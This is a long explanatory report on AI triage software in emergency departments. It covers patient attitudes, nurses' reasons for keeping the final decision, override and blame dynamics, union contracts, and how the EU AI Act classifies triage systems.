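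On written cases, the best recent arrangements have brought clinicians close to the software's level, but the pair has not outperformed the software alone. At the triage desk, the most promising overrides are based on information the software never received, as when the nurse changes the man's 3 to a 2 because he is sweating. As the software improves, a nurse who changes a 2 to a 3 after reading the same complaint and vital signs is more likely to undo a correct urgent rating than to fix an error.

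## When do patients prefer a person, and when do they accept a machine?

Most people are happy for software to book an appointment but want a person to make, or at least review, a medical decision. How strongly they prefer a person depends on how researchers ask. Many people reject AI diagnosis in surveys, but in experiments they often choose it once they know it is accurate. There is less evidence from real emergency departments, and studies there rarely let patients choose freely between a nurse and a machine.

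### What people say in surveys

The most useful independent poll comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, which surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report the results in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. Of those surveyed, 78% would accept AI translating for a patient, but only 26% would accept it without a person's final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them. In their own care, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

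People are also more likely to want to be told about AI when it affects medical decisions. In Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 56% wanted to be told about AI in scheduling and 81% about AI in diagnosis. The question closest to triage comes from an older survey, reported by Healthcare Dive in 2023, in which more than 80% of respondents preferred a human professional for several services, including deciding when to go to the emergency room.

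| Step | Closest survey finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Solid majorities accept AI scheduling, mostly with human review | Yam and colleagues |
| Check-in | 78% accept AI translation, mostly with human review | Yam and colleagues |
| Urgency | Over 80% prefer a person for deciding when to go to the emergency room | Healthcare Dive |
| Diagnosis | 60% are uncomfortable with AI for diagnosis and treatment | Yam and colleagues |

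The percentages in the table come from different questions, so they aren't directly comparable. The general pattern is still plausible, because patients can spot and correct a wrong appointment time but may not learn that their acuity level is wrong until they get worse. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* describes a similar pattern outside medicine. Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online, but less so with AI doing their taxes or driving taxis.

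Survey answers depend heavily on wording. A Gallup poll in November 2026 found patients more open to AI decisions overseen by a clinician than their clinicians assumed (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, and *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) puts the gap at 20 percentage points. That implies about 56% of patients were comfortable, nearly twice Pew's 30%. Mentioning a clinician's oversight probably accounts for much of the difference.

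People respond less favourably to questions that suggest the doctor is handing the decision over to AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, nearly half of respondents were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI instead of independent judgement (Medical Economics, 2026). Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI at all.

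Public acceptance of medical AI has not clearly grown as the technology has improved. In an earlier Pew survey that Healthcare Dive covered, about six in ten adults were uncomfortable with AI diagnosis, much the same share as in 2026. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which the share open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

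Comfort with AI also differs widely between groups. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. The figures were 36% for men and 24% for women. A hospital in a poor district should therefore expect a larger share of patients than the national average to prefer a staffed desk.

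### What people choose in experiments

Survey respondents can ask for a person without giving anything up, but experiments can make people trade one benefit against another. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* and described by EndoAI (2026), each participant compared six pairs of imaginary visits in which AI helped to diagnose a rash. The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits, including how well the AI performed compared with physicians and whether a clinician was present. The study produced 36,000 observations, which implies about 3,000 participants at 12 visits each.

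Accuracy affected participants' choices more than any other feature. A clinician's presence still raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). If that figure is in percentage points, as is usual for experiments of this type, and half the visits included a clinician, participants chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Participants valued having a clinician, but many gave one up when the other visit was better in other ways.

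In an earlier choice experiment, 52.9% of participants chose a human clinician and 47.1% chose AI. HealthITAnalytics reports that more people chose the AI when the researchers told them it was accurate or that their own doctor supported it. But a patient with a rash and a planned appointment has time to compare options, while a man with chest discomfort may care more about who can see him first.

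### A simulated emergency department

Nare and Jurewicz (2024) studied a setting closer to triage in *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems*. Twelve volunteers in Oklahoma played patients in a mock waiting room. They first read about the warning signs of a heart attack, then received written symptoms to report and learned whether their risk was low, medium or high.

Each volunteer went through the process three ways. In one, they entered the symptoms on a tablet and got the result from it. In another, an experimenter playing the clinician helped them enter the symptoms and confirmed the tablet's result. In the third, they told the experimenter their symptoms and heard the result from the experimenter, without any tablet. After each, they rated their trust in the result from 1 to 10.

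| Average trust rating | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet alone | 8.08 | 6.91 | 8.58 | 7.86 |
| Tablet and person | 9.25 | 8.42 | 9.58 | 9.08 |
| Person alone | 8.67 | 8.50 | 9.17 | 8.78 |

Volunteers trusted the result significantly more when a person took part. The tablet with a person scored slightly higher than the person alone, but chance could easily explain that difference. Even the tablet alone scored nearly 8 out of 10, so the volunteers didn't reject it.

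Trust was also significantly higher in the high-risk scenario than in the medium-risk one. The low-risk scenario scored above the medium-risk one too, so ambiguity explains the pattern better than the stakes do. The high-risk patient had severe chest pain, shortness of breath, sweating and nausea, which matched what the volunteers had just read about heart attacks. The medium-risk patient had sweating, nausea and mild chest discomfort, which could have been heartburn. Trust in the tablet alone was lowest for this patient, who closely resembles the man with indigestion.

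The experimenter provided both confirmation and help with entering symptoms, so the experiment can't separate the value of one from the other. The volunteers were few and mostly young, and none was afraid of dying. The researchers also made sure every risk rating was correct, so the person raised trust without making the answer more accurate. That is a problem for a hospital that plans to use patients' trust as evidence that its human check works.

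### What patients do in a hospital

In April 2025, emergency patients at Marburg University Hospital in Germany tried an automated assessment, which Russ, Mross and colleagues (2025) describe in *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*. Each patient sat in a cabin where sensors measured vital signs and an avatar on a screen asked about symptoms. A language model then proposed one of five urgency levels and a suspected diagnosis, and wrote a report for staff to check.

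Of the 20 patients who took part, 80% felt safe and 80% would recommend the system, but only 65% felt included in clinical decisions and 60% thought the information they received was of high quality.

With only 20 patients, 80% is a rough estimate. If they were a random sample of similar patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. They weren't a random sample, because five of the 25 people the researchers approached declined. If all five would have felt unsafe, the share would fall to 16 out of 25, or 64%.

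How patients were selected before that point matters more. Staff had already triaged everyone and invited only walk-in patients in the two least urgent categories who spoke enough German. Fourteen of the 20 were trauma surgery patients, most with injured limbs. The patients may have felt safe partly because a clinician had already judged that they could wait, and because ordinary care followed. One of the researchers founded Ada Health, whose symptom checker was part of the system, although the company had no role in the study.

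In the pilot, some patients with minor problems completed a ten-minute automated interview and liked it. The pilot had no comparison group assessed only by a nurse, and it can't show how the man with indigestion would feel if software alone told him to wait.

Many more patients have used British check-in kiosks, including 61% of adult patients at the two hospitals mentioned earlier. That figure doesn't show how many preferred the kiosk, because staff may have steered patients to it, a queue at the desk may have made it more attractive, and some of the other 39% may have been too ill to use it.

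Patients also show their preferences by leaving before they are seen. Ashour and El-Banna found reports that tele-triage (remote assessment) cut the share of patients who did so by 2 to 8 percentage points. They also found reports of 15% to 40% reductions in the time to clinical assessment. Since tele-triage often connects the patient to a clinician by video, these results are better evidence that people dislike waiting than that they accept a machine's judgement.

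Many people consult AI about their health outside hospitals. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 32% of American adults had turned to AI for health information or advice. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that more than half of recent users did so before or after seeing a doctor. Someone who asks a chatbot about indigestion at home, where he can ignore the answer, may still expect a nurse to decide how long he waits at the hospital.

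### Why people avoid algorithms, and why they sometimes follow them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) made the term "algorithm aversion" widely known. In one of their experiments, the task was to predict how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's predictions or on a person's.

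Participants who had watched the model were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) similarly found that people relied less on an algorithm after it erred, though some of that reliance returned when they could see the algorithm learning.

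Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A patient who can ask for a review of his acuity level has a little of the same control.

This research applies to patients less well than it seems to, because Dietvorst's participants watched a long series of predictions and learned which were wrong, while an emergency patient sees only his own rating and usually can't tell whether it is correct. A news report about a fatal kiosk error could have a similar effect on him, but the experiments didn't test that.

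In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment and said that either a doctor or a computer would carry it out. The two had the same record of accuracy, but 40% of students signed up for the doctor and 26% for the computer (also reported by Healthcare Dive).

The researchers attributed much of this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will treat patients as average cases and ignore what makes them different. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. People were less reluctant when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or said that it would support a doctor who made the decision. In market research by the Angus Reid Forum USA, some people similarly felt that care should be based on the individual and not on algorithms.

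Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) disputed Longoni's interpretation in a commentary, arguing that patients in the same experiments preferred AI when it performed better than the human provider. Longoni and her co-authors replied that people weigh their dislike of AI against its accuracy, so a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh the dislike. The two positions are compatible, and the rash experiment supports both, since accuracy mattered most but the clinician's presence also mattered.

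The belief about uniqueness has some basis, since software with no record that the man is sweating misses something particular to him. But a hurried nurse can also treat him as just another case of indigestion.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then saw advice and could revise it. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

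weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice is how far they move from their first guess towards it, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 70 kg, sees advice of 80 kg and revises to 74 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.4. In the first experiment, participants gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

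The findings disagree partly because the studies compared the algorithm with different kinds of people. Logg's participants compared an algorithm with other people who were guessing, while Longoni's students compared a computer with a doctor. Hou and Jung (2021) tested this explanation in *Who Is the Expert?* and produced both aversion and appreciation by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm. People preferred whichever seemed more competent. In a working paper, Logg and Schlund (2024) proposed that findings also differ because people say they prefer human advice when the question is hypothetical but lean towards algorithms when they make real judgements.

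If both explanations are right, surveys may overstate how many patients would refuse software when they actually arrive at an emergency department. The finding that patients are less willing to have software replace a triage nurse than a clerk would still hold, because they see the nurse as an expert.

### What moves the preference

Patients prefer a person when the stakes are higher, but not in every case. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes two national surveys in which most people were reluctant to use AI to diagnose their condition but saw potential in it for diagnosing cancer. Because cancer is such a serious diagnosis, respondents probably also considered whether AI could add something a doctor might miss. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) notes that the same person may accept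 AI at one visit and feel uncomfortable with it at another.

A long wait makes software more attractive, especially if a person is available as backup. The most direct figures come from a 2026 Salesforce survey of more than 3,200 patients in eight countries. Salesforce sells AI agents to hospitals, so it benefits from evidence of demand. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients prefer healthcare providers' AI agents to public chatbots*, 49% preferred AI agents to people if this avoided a wait, but only when human backup was visible and accessible. About 90% said a clear way to reach a person was essential for trusting AI medical support.

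Because the company has an interest in the results, the 49% figure is less reliable than the reported demand for backup, which independent polls also found. The questions were also mainly about tasks such as billing and rescheduling. A patient who would let software move an appointment might not let it decide that his chest discomfort can wait an hour.

Concern about privacy can lead patients to prefer either a machine or a person. Some want privacy from other people, which a touchscreen helps provide. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people why they used health chatbots, 35% wanted information about subjects they were uncomfortable talking about. Other patients want privacy from whoever holds the data, and a touchscreen doesn't address that concern. In Pew's main survey, 51% of adults expected AI to make the security of health information worse.

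There is little direct evidence that patients whom staff have treated badly prefer a machine, though some have good reason to. Someone whose pain nurses once dismissed because of past drug use, for example, has reason to want an assessor that doesn't judge him. The Kaiser study found that nurses are more likely to undertriage Black patients, yet in polling between 2022 and 2026, the share of Black adults who expected AI to worsen health outcomes rose by about 12 percentage points. Race is only a crude indicator of how staff have treated someone, but these figures don't suggest that unequal treatment by people makes patients trust software.

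They may be right to be wary. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas gave AI models the records of real emergency patients, in pairs who had looked equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later got worse. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that adding one stigmatising detail to a record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. Patients can't avoid a nurse's prejudice by choosing a model if the notes it reads already contain that prejudice.

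Of these conditions, knowing the tool's record has the best experimental support. Patients are more likely to choose a tool when they are told it is accurate, so a hospital that publishes its own results may need fewer staff to reassure them. But the figures must come from patients who used the kiosk, not from completed patient records.

In a summer survey by the Pew Research Center, 53% of adults felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

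### Is a preference reason enough to provide a person?

Suppose a kiosk and a nurse are equally accurate, but a patient wants the nurse. Whether the hospital still has a reason to grant his wish depends on why he wants her. If he believes that nurses make fewer mistakes, the hospital can show him evidence that the kiosk is as accurate. If he wants someone to listen to him while he is frightened, or to be answerable for the decision, the kiosk's accuracy doesn't meet that wish.

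The second kind of wish is a good reason to offer the patient a person. Hospitals exist partly to relieve distress, and a patient who feels unheard may leave or stop reporting symptoms. But his preference alone doesn't justify making a nurse approve every patient's triage level, because other patients need the nurse's time too.

Suppose 15 people arrive in an hour and a nurse takes four minutes to triage each one, about the usual time that Russ and colleagues cite. Triaging everybody takes the whole hour. If ten accept the kiosk and five ask for the nurse, she spends 20 minutes on those five and has 40 minutes to recheck people already waiting. Assuming the kiosk is as accurate as the nurse, the ten lose nothing they wanted, and she is more likely to notice if anyone in the waiting room gets worse.

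This is fair only if patients can realistically choose the nurse. If asking for her adds half an hour to the wait, patients who are uncomfortable with software will be seen later, and in Pew's survey those were more often women and people on low incomes. A hospital could avoid this by putting both groups in one queue, ordered by urgency and arrival time.

Someone at the desk who doesn't set acuity levels can also meet many of these wishes. Letting that person override any rating could make good software's ratings worse, a danger that Emanuel and colleagues also described in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, according to Medical Economics. At triage, meeting one patient's preference for a human decision could then delay care for a sicker patient who hadn't asked for one.

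Hospitals should also tell patients truthfully what the nurse does. If she only reads out the triage level the kiosk assigned, the man may trust it more, as the volunteers in Oklahoma did, and wrongly believe that she judged his case herself. If he asked for a person because he wanted her judgement, he hasn't received it.

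## Why do nurses and doctors insist on keeping the decision?

Most emergency staff interviewed about triage software like the idea, as long as they can overrule it. They want to make the final decision because they value their professional judgement and worry about patient safety, being blamed for errors they didn't cause, extra work, losing skills and losing their jobs. Some of these are reasons for a nurse to decide about each patient. Others are complaints about how hospitals choose software, count work or punish mistakes, which a hospital could address without giving the nurse a veto.

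### What users say and what others imagine

The largest study of people who have used a triage tool is the Shanghai survey by Jiang and colleagues, in which 162 of 196 eligible nurses gave usable answers. Nurses liked the system more if it suited the pace of their work, if they understood its reasons, and if they felt able to question or override it without fear of punishment. The researchers call this last feeling "psychological safety". A nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on it tended to score 0.40 standard deviations higher on attitude to the system. The corresponding figures were 0.48 for suiting the pace of work and 0.39 for understanding the system's reasons.

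These are only associations, and nurses who liked the system may have described everything about it more kindly. The study also doesn't report how many nurses were in favour. Because nurses still chose the final triage level, their answers can't show how they would feel about losing that decision.

Mao and colleagues interviewed nurses who had used the system and nurses who had not. The users thought it reduced errors from fatigue and differences between experienced and inexperienced nurses. They knew they could change its rating but had no clear rule for when to do so. The non-users were less sure what their job would be, and one asked whether she or the AI would take the lead. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, and one of the two hospitals had already adopted such a system, so some nurses may have held back criticism.

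*Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023) asked nine health service practitioners in Britain to imagine working with DAISY, a prototype from the University of York. DAISY guides patients through entering their symptoms and measuring their own vital signs. It then applies rules devised by a medical expert and suggests possible diagnoses and tests, which a practitioner approves, changes or rejects.

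The researchers used a language model to label the emotion in each interview passage. It rated 52 of the 68 passages about DAISY (76%) as positive, compared with 63% of all interview passages. This measure is crude and partly reflects how gloomily people talked about emergency care in general. One participant would have refused to use the system. When the others praised it, it had not yet slowed them down or given them a wrong answer.

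A Romanian survey helps show whether clinicians are unusually resistant to AI. Petrica, Marza and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Department Triage: Perspective of Human Professionals*, 2025) sorted 151 health and IT professionals into three groups by attitude to AI: 39 were cautious, 35 enthusiastic and 77 in between. The group sizes imply that 20 of the 82 health professionals were cautious (24%), compared with 19 of the other 69 people (28%). The health professionals were less often enthusiastic (18% against 29%), but only 8 of the 82 thought AI could play no role in emergency triage.

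The three groups differed more clearly in how much they enjoyed using such technology than in the other motives the survey measured. The respondents were volunteers from professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for emergency staff in general. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that doctors and nurses are protecting their professional roles while engineers see the benefits.

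### Patient safety

Nurses who object on safety grounds can point to the Epic Sepsis Model, which was less accurate in use than its maker, the medical records company Epic, had advertised. Epic replies in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the tool, and that a second version performs better.

Hospitals also argue that such tools make patients safer. Kaiser Permanente, the American health system whose triage errors Sax and colleagues counted, runs a program that analyses hospital patients' data every hour and warns staff about those likely to deteriorate. Kaiser estimated that the program saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media. Kaiser was assessing its own product, but if the estimate is even partly right, rejecting such tools would also lead to deaths.

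The Epic case is a good reason to test a tool locally before relying on it. It is a weaker reason to give nurses the final decision on every patient, because doing so makes patients safer only if nurses correct more errors than they introduce.

### Professional judgement

The York participants spoke most warmly about what they notice in a patient. One described patients whose numbers are all fine but about whom "I just do not like what I am looking at". Another said that quiet patients are often the sickest. Studies of nurses' worry support them, but a nurse can notice and record such signs without setting the triage level.

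A panel of nursing leaders convened by the American Nurses Association in April 2026 concluded that nurses must be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant (2026). One argument for this is that someone has to answer to the patient, and a nurse can't honestly answer for a rating she had no power to change. This argument doesn't require nurses to be more accurate than software, but it does require them to have enough time and information to decide for themselves.

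Some York participants also saw a drawback to human judgement, because patients might disclose domestic abuse more readily to a machine that can't disapprove of them.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

One of the Shanghai nurses asked who would be responsible if she followed the system's prompt and a patient was treated too late. American nurses raise the same problem. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. The American Nurses Association (2026) also lists unclear liability among the main risks of AI.

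Nurses fear being blamed for failures they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Suppose the software rates the sweating man a 3, the nurse confirms it, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. The record shows her name beside the wrong level. It probably doesn't show that a clerk chose "indigestion" from a list, that a manager set the cut-off for level 2, or that she had four minutes to assess him while other patients waited. She deserves some of the blame if she could see him sweating and didn't think about it. If the error came from the cut-off or from a fact nobody gave her, she is taking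 the blame for other people's decisions.

Now suppose the software correctly rates him a 2, and she changes it to a 3 because his pain began after a heavy meal. This time she did control the outcome, so Elish's idea fits less well. But the record makes her look reckless, since it shows that she set aside a correct warning. An investigator who sees only this case won't know whether her earlier overrides were usually right.

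Fear of blame can therefore change what nurses do. Suppose a nurse disagrees with the software about whether a patient is urgent and is 60% sure that she is right. Suppose also that her hospital blames nurses twice as harshly for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong rating. If she accepts the rating, she has a 60% chance of one unit of blame, or 0.6 on average. If she overrides it, she has a 40% chance of two units, or 0.8 on average. She can expect less blame for accepting a rating that she thinks is probably wrong, unless she is more than two-thirds sure that she is right.

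Nurses probably risk more blame for rating a patient's urgency too low than too high. A nurse who needlessly moves one patient up to level 2 rarely gets into trouble, so fear of blame may lead her to overtriage and to accept the software's high ratings even when she has good reason to lower them.

The Shanghai survey suggests that how a department treats its nurses matters more than the risk of error. Nurses who saw more risk of clinical mistakes and legal trouble liked the system about as much as those who saw less. High perceived risk may have made nurses who liked the system less willing to use it, but that effect was small and could be due to chance. Psychological safety was much more clearly linked to their attitudes.

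Some nurses say they have been penalized for overriding software. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses describe working on Kaiser's telephone advice and triage lines. One of them, Pa Vue, a union representative who has attended performance meetings, says she has seen nurses receive lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendations. A California bill would protect clinicians from retaliation for such overrides.

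Kaiser says its call-centre tools support quality assurance and are subject to human review. That doesn't answer Vue's claim, because a human reviewer can also mark a nurse down for disagreeing with the software. Seven nurses are too few to show how common the practice is. Telephone nurses also can't see the patient, so they have fewer grounds to override the software than a nurse at the desk.

Other nurses can't override at all. In a 2024 union survey, 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions of patients' outcomes and risks said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement, as Advisory Board (2024) reports. The survey wasn't about triage, and union members who dislike these systems may have been more likely to respond. But a nurse who must act on a score she can't change is in the position Elish describes.

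### Extra work

Staff expect triage software to save time, but some users have found it adds work. A Shanghai nurse recalled that so many windows popped up as she entered one patient's details that five or six more people were queuing when she finished. In York, one practitioner thought DAISY might halve the triage nurse's workload, while another said they would "always double check everything it did".

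Whether a tool saves time depends largely on how much of its work the nurse repeats. A nurse who spends four minutes on each patient needs an hour for 15 patients. Suppose the software takes the history, which saves her two minutes per patient, and she needs one minute to read its summary. The 15 patients then take 45 minutes, or 75 minutes if she doesn't trust the summary and asks all the questions again.

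Monitoring tools can also create work through false alarms. In IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, says there are so many false alarms that she finds it hard to tell which alerts are accurate.

A tool may also save time for someone other than the nurse. Some nurses told Wells and Park that Timpani, a program that plans nurses' shifts, had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA Healthcare, which uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, replied that the program had saved nurse managers a lot of time, according to the Chinese news service Gelonghui (2026). Both accounts can be true, since they concern different staff.

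HCA also objected that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure how well software works. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United. They acknowledge that a sample this small can't show how common these experiences are. According to Tech Policy Press, the union is also more hostile to hospital AI than most American unions are to AI in their own workplaces. The report is useful for learning what can go wrong with scheduling, monitoring and record-keeping tools, but it doesn't examine triage.

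Extra work is a reason to improve or abandon a tool, but a poor reason for nurses and doctors to keep the decision, because approving every rating also adds work.

### Loss of skill

Nurses who rely on software may get worse at triage without it (deskilling). The American Nurses Association's panel warned that relying too much on AI could erode professional judgement. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may tend to follow the system when a patient is complex, because they lack experience. If they do so for years, they may never develop the judgement needed to correct the system.

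Losing the habit of rating patients would matter even in a hospital with very good software. One Shanghai nurse worried that the system would freeze at a busy time and force staff to triage by hand. Nurses who were out of practice would then be slower and less accurate when the queue was longest. They would also be less able to catch the software's mistakes while it was running.

The panel's warning is the shared opinion of nursing leaders, and none of the four staff studies measured nurses' skill over time. On the American wards where nurses scored how worried they were, those with less than a year's experience were right less often than their colleagues. Practice therefore probably improves judgement, but this doesn't show that software takes the skill away. A tool that explains its ratings might even teach new nurses, for example by repeatedly pointing out low oxygen levels they had overlooked.

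The fear that nurses will lose their skills is a reason to give them regular practice at rating patients unaided, but they could get that practice without deciding about every patient.

### Jobs

Hospitals can use triage software to employ fewer people, and some staff say this has begun. Harimandir Khalsa assesses psychiatric patients at a Kaiser centre in Walnut Creek, California. Her triage team shrank from nine people to three in just over three years, while some of its work moved to automated tools, as Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*. The timing doesn't show how many of the six jobs were lost because of software. A union also alleges that Kaiser's online tool screens mental health patients without a clinician reviewing them in real time, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health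 patients* (2026).

In a general statement to KFF Health News, Kaiser said that "AI tools don't make medical decisions" and that its care teams remain at the centre of decision-making. A hospital could keep to that and still employ fewer people, if one nurse approves ratings that three used to make.

Software companies often present their tools as an answer to a nursing shortage. Wells and Park dispute that there is a shortage, and argue that hospitals are understaffed because they cut costs. If they are right, a hospital that saves nurses' time with triage software may cut a nursing job instead of having the nurse recheck patients in the waiting room.

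Staff who fear for their jobs have an interest in finding fault with software, just as vendors have an interest in praising it. That is a reason to test the staff's safety claims, not to dismiss them. Protecting jobs is a poor reason to keep the decision with a human if the patient gains nothing from it. But the man with indigestion does gain from a nurse who is free to notice that he has turned grey, whether a person or software set his triage level.

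### What staff have won

Unions have started to write these demands into contracts. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract with the hospital's first agreement on AI. Their union, which represents about 1,500 nurses there, says it protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement, according to Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*. Eleven days earlier, 99% of voting nurses had authorised a strike, though staffing was a major issue and AI was only one part of the deal. The hospital's owner said it was extremely pleased with the contract, mentioning pay and benefits but not AI.

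Pairing staffing ratios with the right to override makes sense. That right is of little use to a nurse who has no time to look at the patient, and a ratio alone wouldn't stop a manager from marking her down for overriding the software.

New York nurses won similar terms after a long strike in early 2026. The contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai include safeguards on AI (AJMC, 2026), as does the deal that more than 4,000 NewYork-Presbyterian nurses reached in February (Fortune, 2026). However, in The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*, a dozen Montefiore nurses say that the hospital replaced them with AI software in breach of the terms they had just won.

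At Kaiser, nurses campaigned against a tool that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses and patients on the phone. Kaiser began testing it in summer 2024 and stopped that November, after nurses signed a petition, though union representatives heard that it might return. One nurse told The Markup that it "would grade us wrong all the time". The nurses also say that managers question them about calls longer than 15 minutes. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance.

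The nurses couldn't say whether short calls had harmed anyone, because they don't learn what happens to patients after the call. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints about call times. This is weak reassurance, since a patient who got two pieces of advice may not know that the nurse wanted to give a third.

Other Kaiser unions have been more cooperative. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, followed talks in 2025 between Kaiser and an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 of its workers. The two sides agreed that AI should "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". They set up a task force of five members from each side to share plans for new technology and discuss concerns.

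The unions and managers disagreed mainly about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers defined the problem that software was meant to solve. The managers wanted to move quickly and doubted that this was practical, partly because of confidentiality. Kochan had presented his ideas on worker involvement to both sides before the talks, so he wasn't a detached observer. The agreement also addresses a problem that an override can't. By the time a nurse at the desk uses a program, others have already decided which outcomes it predicts and where its cut-offs lie.

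### Do nurses differ too much from one another?

A patient's triage level can depend on which nurse is at the desk. The man with indigestion got a 2 from one competent nurse and a 3 from another. This inconsistency is one of the better arguments against leaving nurses to decide alone. The Shanghai users valued their system partly because it applies the same standards whoever is on duty, and some York participants hoped that DAISY would make triage reports more consistent.

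Kaiser's nurses chose the wrong level in about a third of visits, but they might all have made the same mistakes, so this isn't direct evidence of this problem. The TriageGO study is more relevant because some of its nurses were more accurate than the tool and others were less accurate. But in the Hong Kong study, two senior nurses who read the same notes agreed closely. Experienced nurses may therefore apply a scale in much the same way and differ mainly in what they ask and notice.

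Consistency also matters less than accuracy. A program that gives a triage score of 3 to every sweating man who says "indigestion" is consistent, but it repeats the same error in every hospital that uses it. If two nurses disagree about how to score these men, at least some of them will see a doctor sooner.

Showing every nurse the same recommendation could make their ratings more consistent, but each override brings back some of the variation. If nurses always have final authority, a nurse whose overrides make the software's ratings worse has as much power as one whose overrides improve them.

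## What does European law require of the human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to give competent staff the power to override triage software, but it won't require staff to approve every triage level. Data protection law, which already applies, comes closer to requiring a human decision for each patient. Under that law, a nurse's name on the record isn't enough to prove that a person made the decision.

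### How the AI Act covers triage software

The EU published the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Triage software can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is a medical device.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers software that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems", in the amended text that Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. Read literally, the last clause refers to dispatching triage systems, which leaves it unclear whether the point covers triage software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*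 (2026) removes most of the doubt by giving software that prioritises patients in emergency departments as an example of a high-risk system.

Under a separate rule, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that the law requires an outside body to assess before sale. Only the lowest-risk devices are exempt from this assessment, according to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Software like TriageGO, which estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care, would probably count as a medical device in Europe.

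It is less clear whether such a device also falls under point 5(d). Osborne Clarke thinks that both rules apply. But the Commission's emergency department example covers only tools that make no clinical assessment, and another paragraph of the draft assigns triage systems to Annex III if they are *not* medical devices. The software is high-risk on either reading, but the answer affects when the rules start and whether hospital staff must tell patients about the software.

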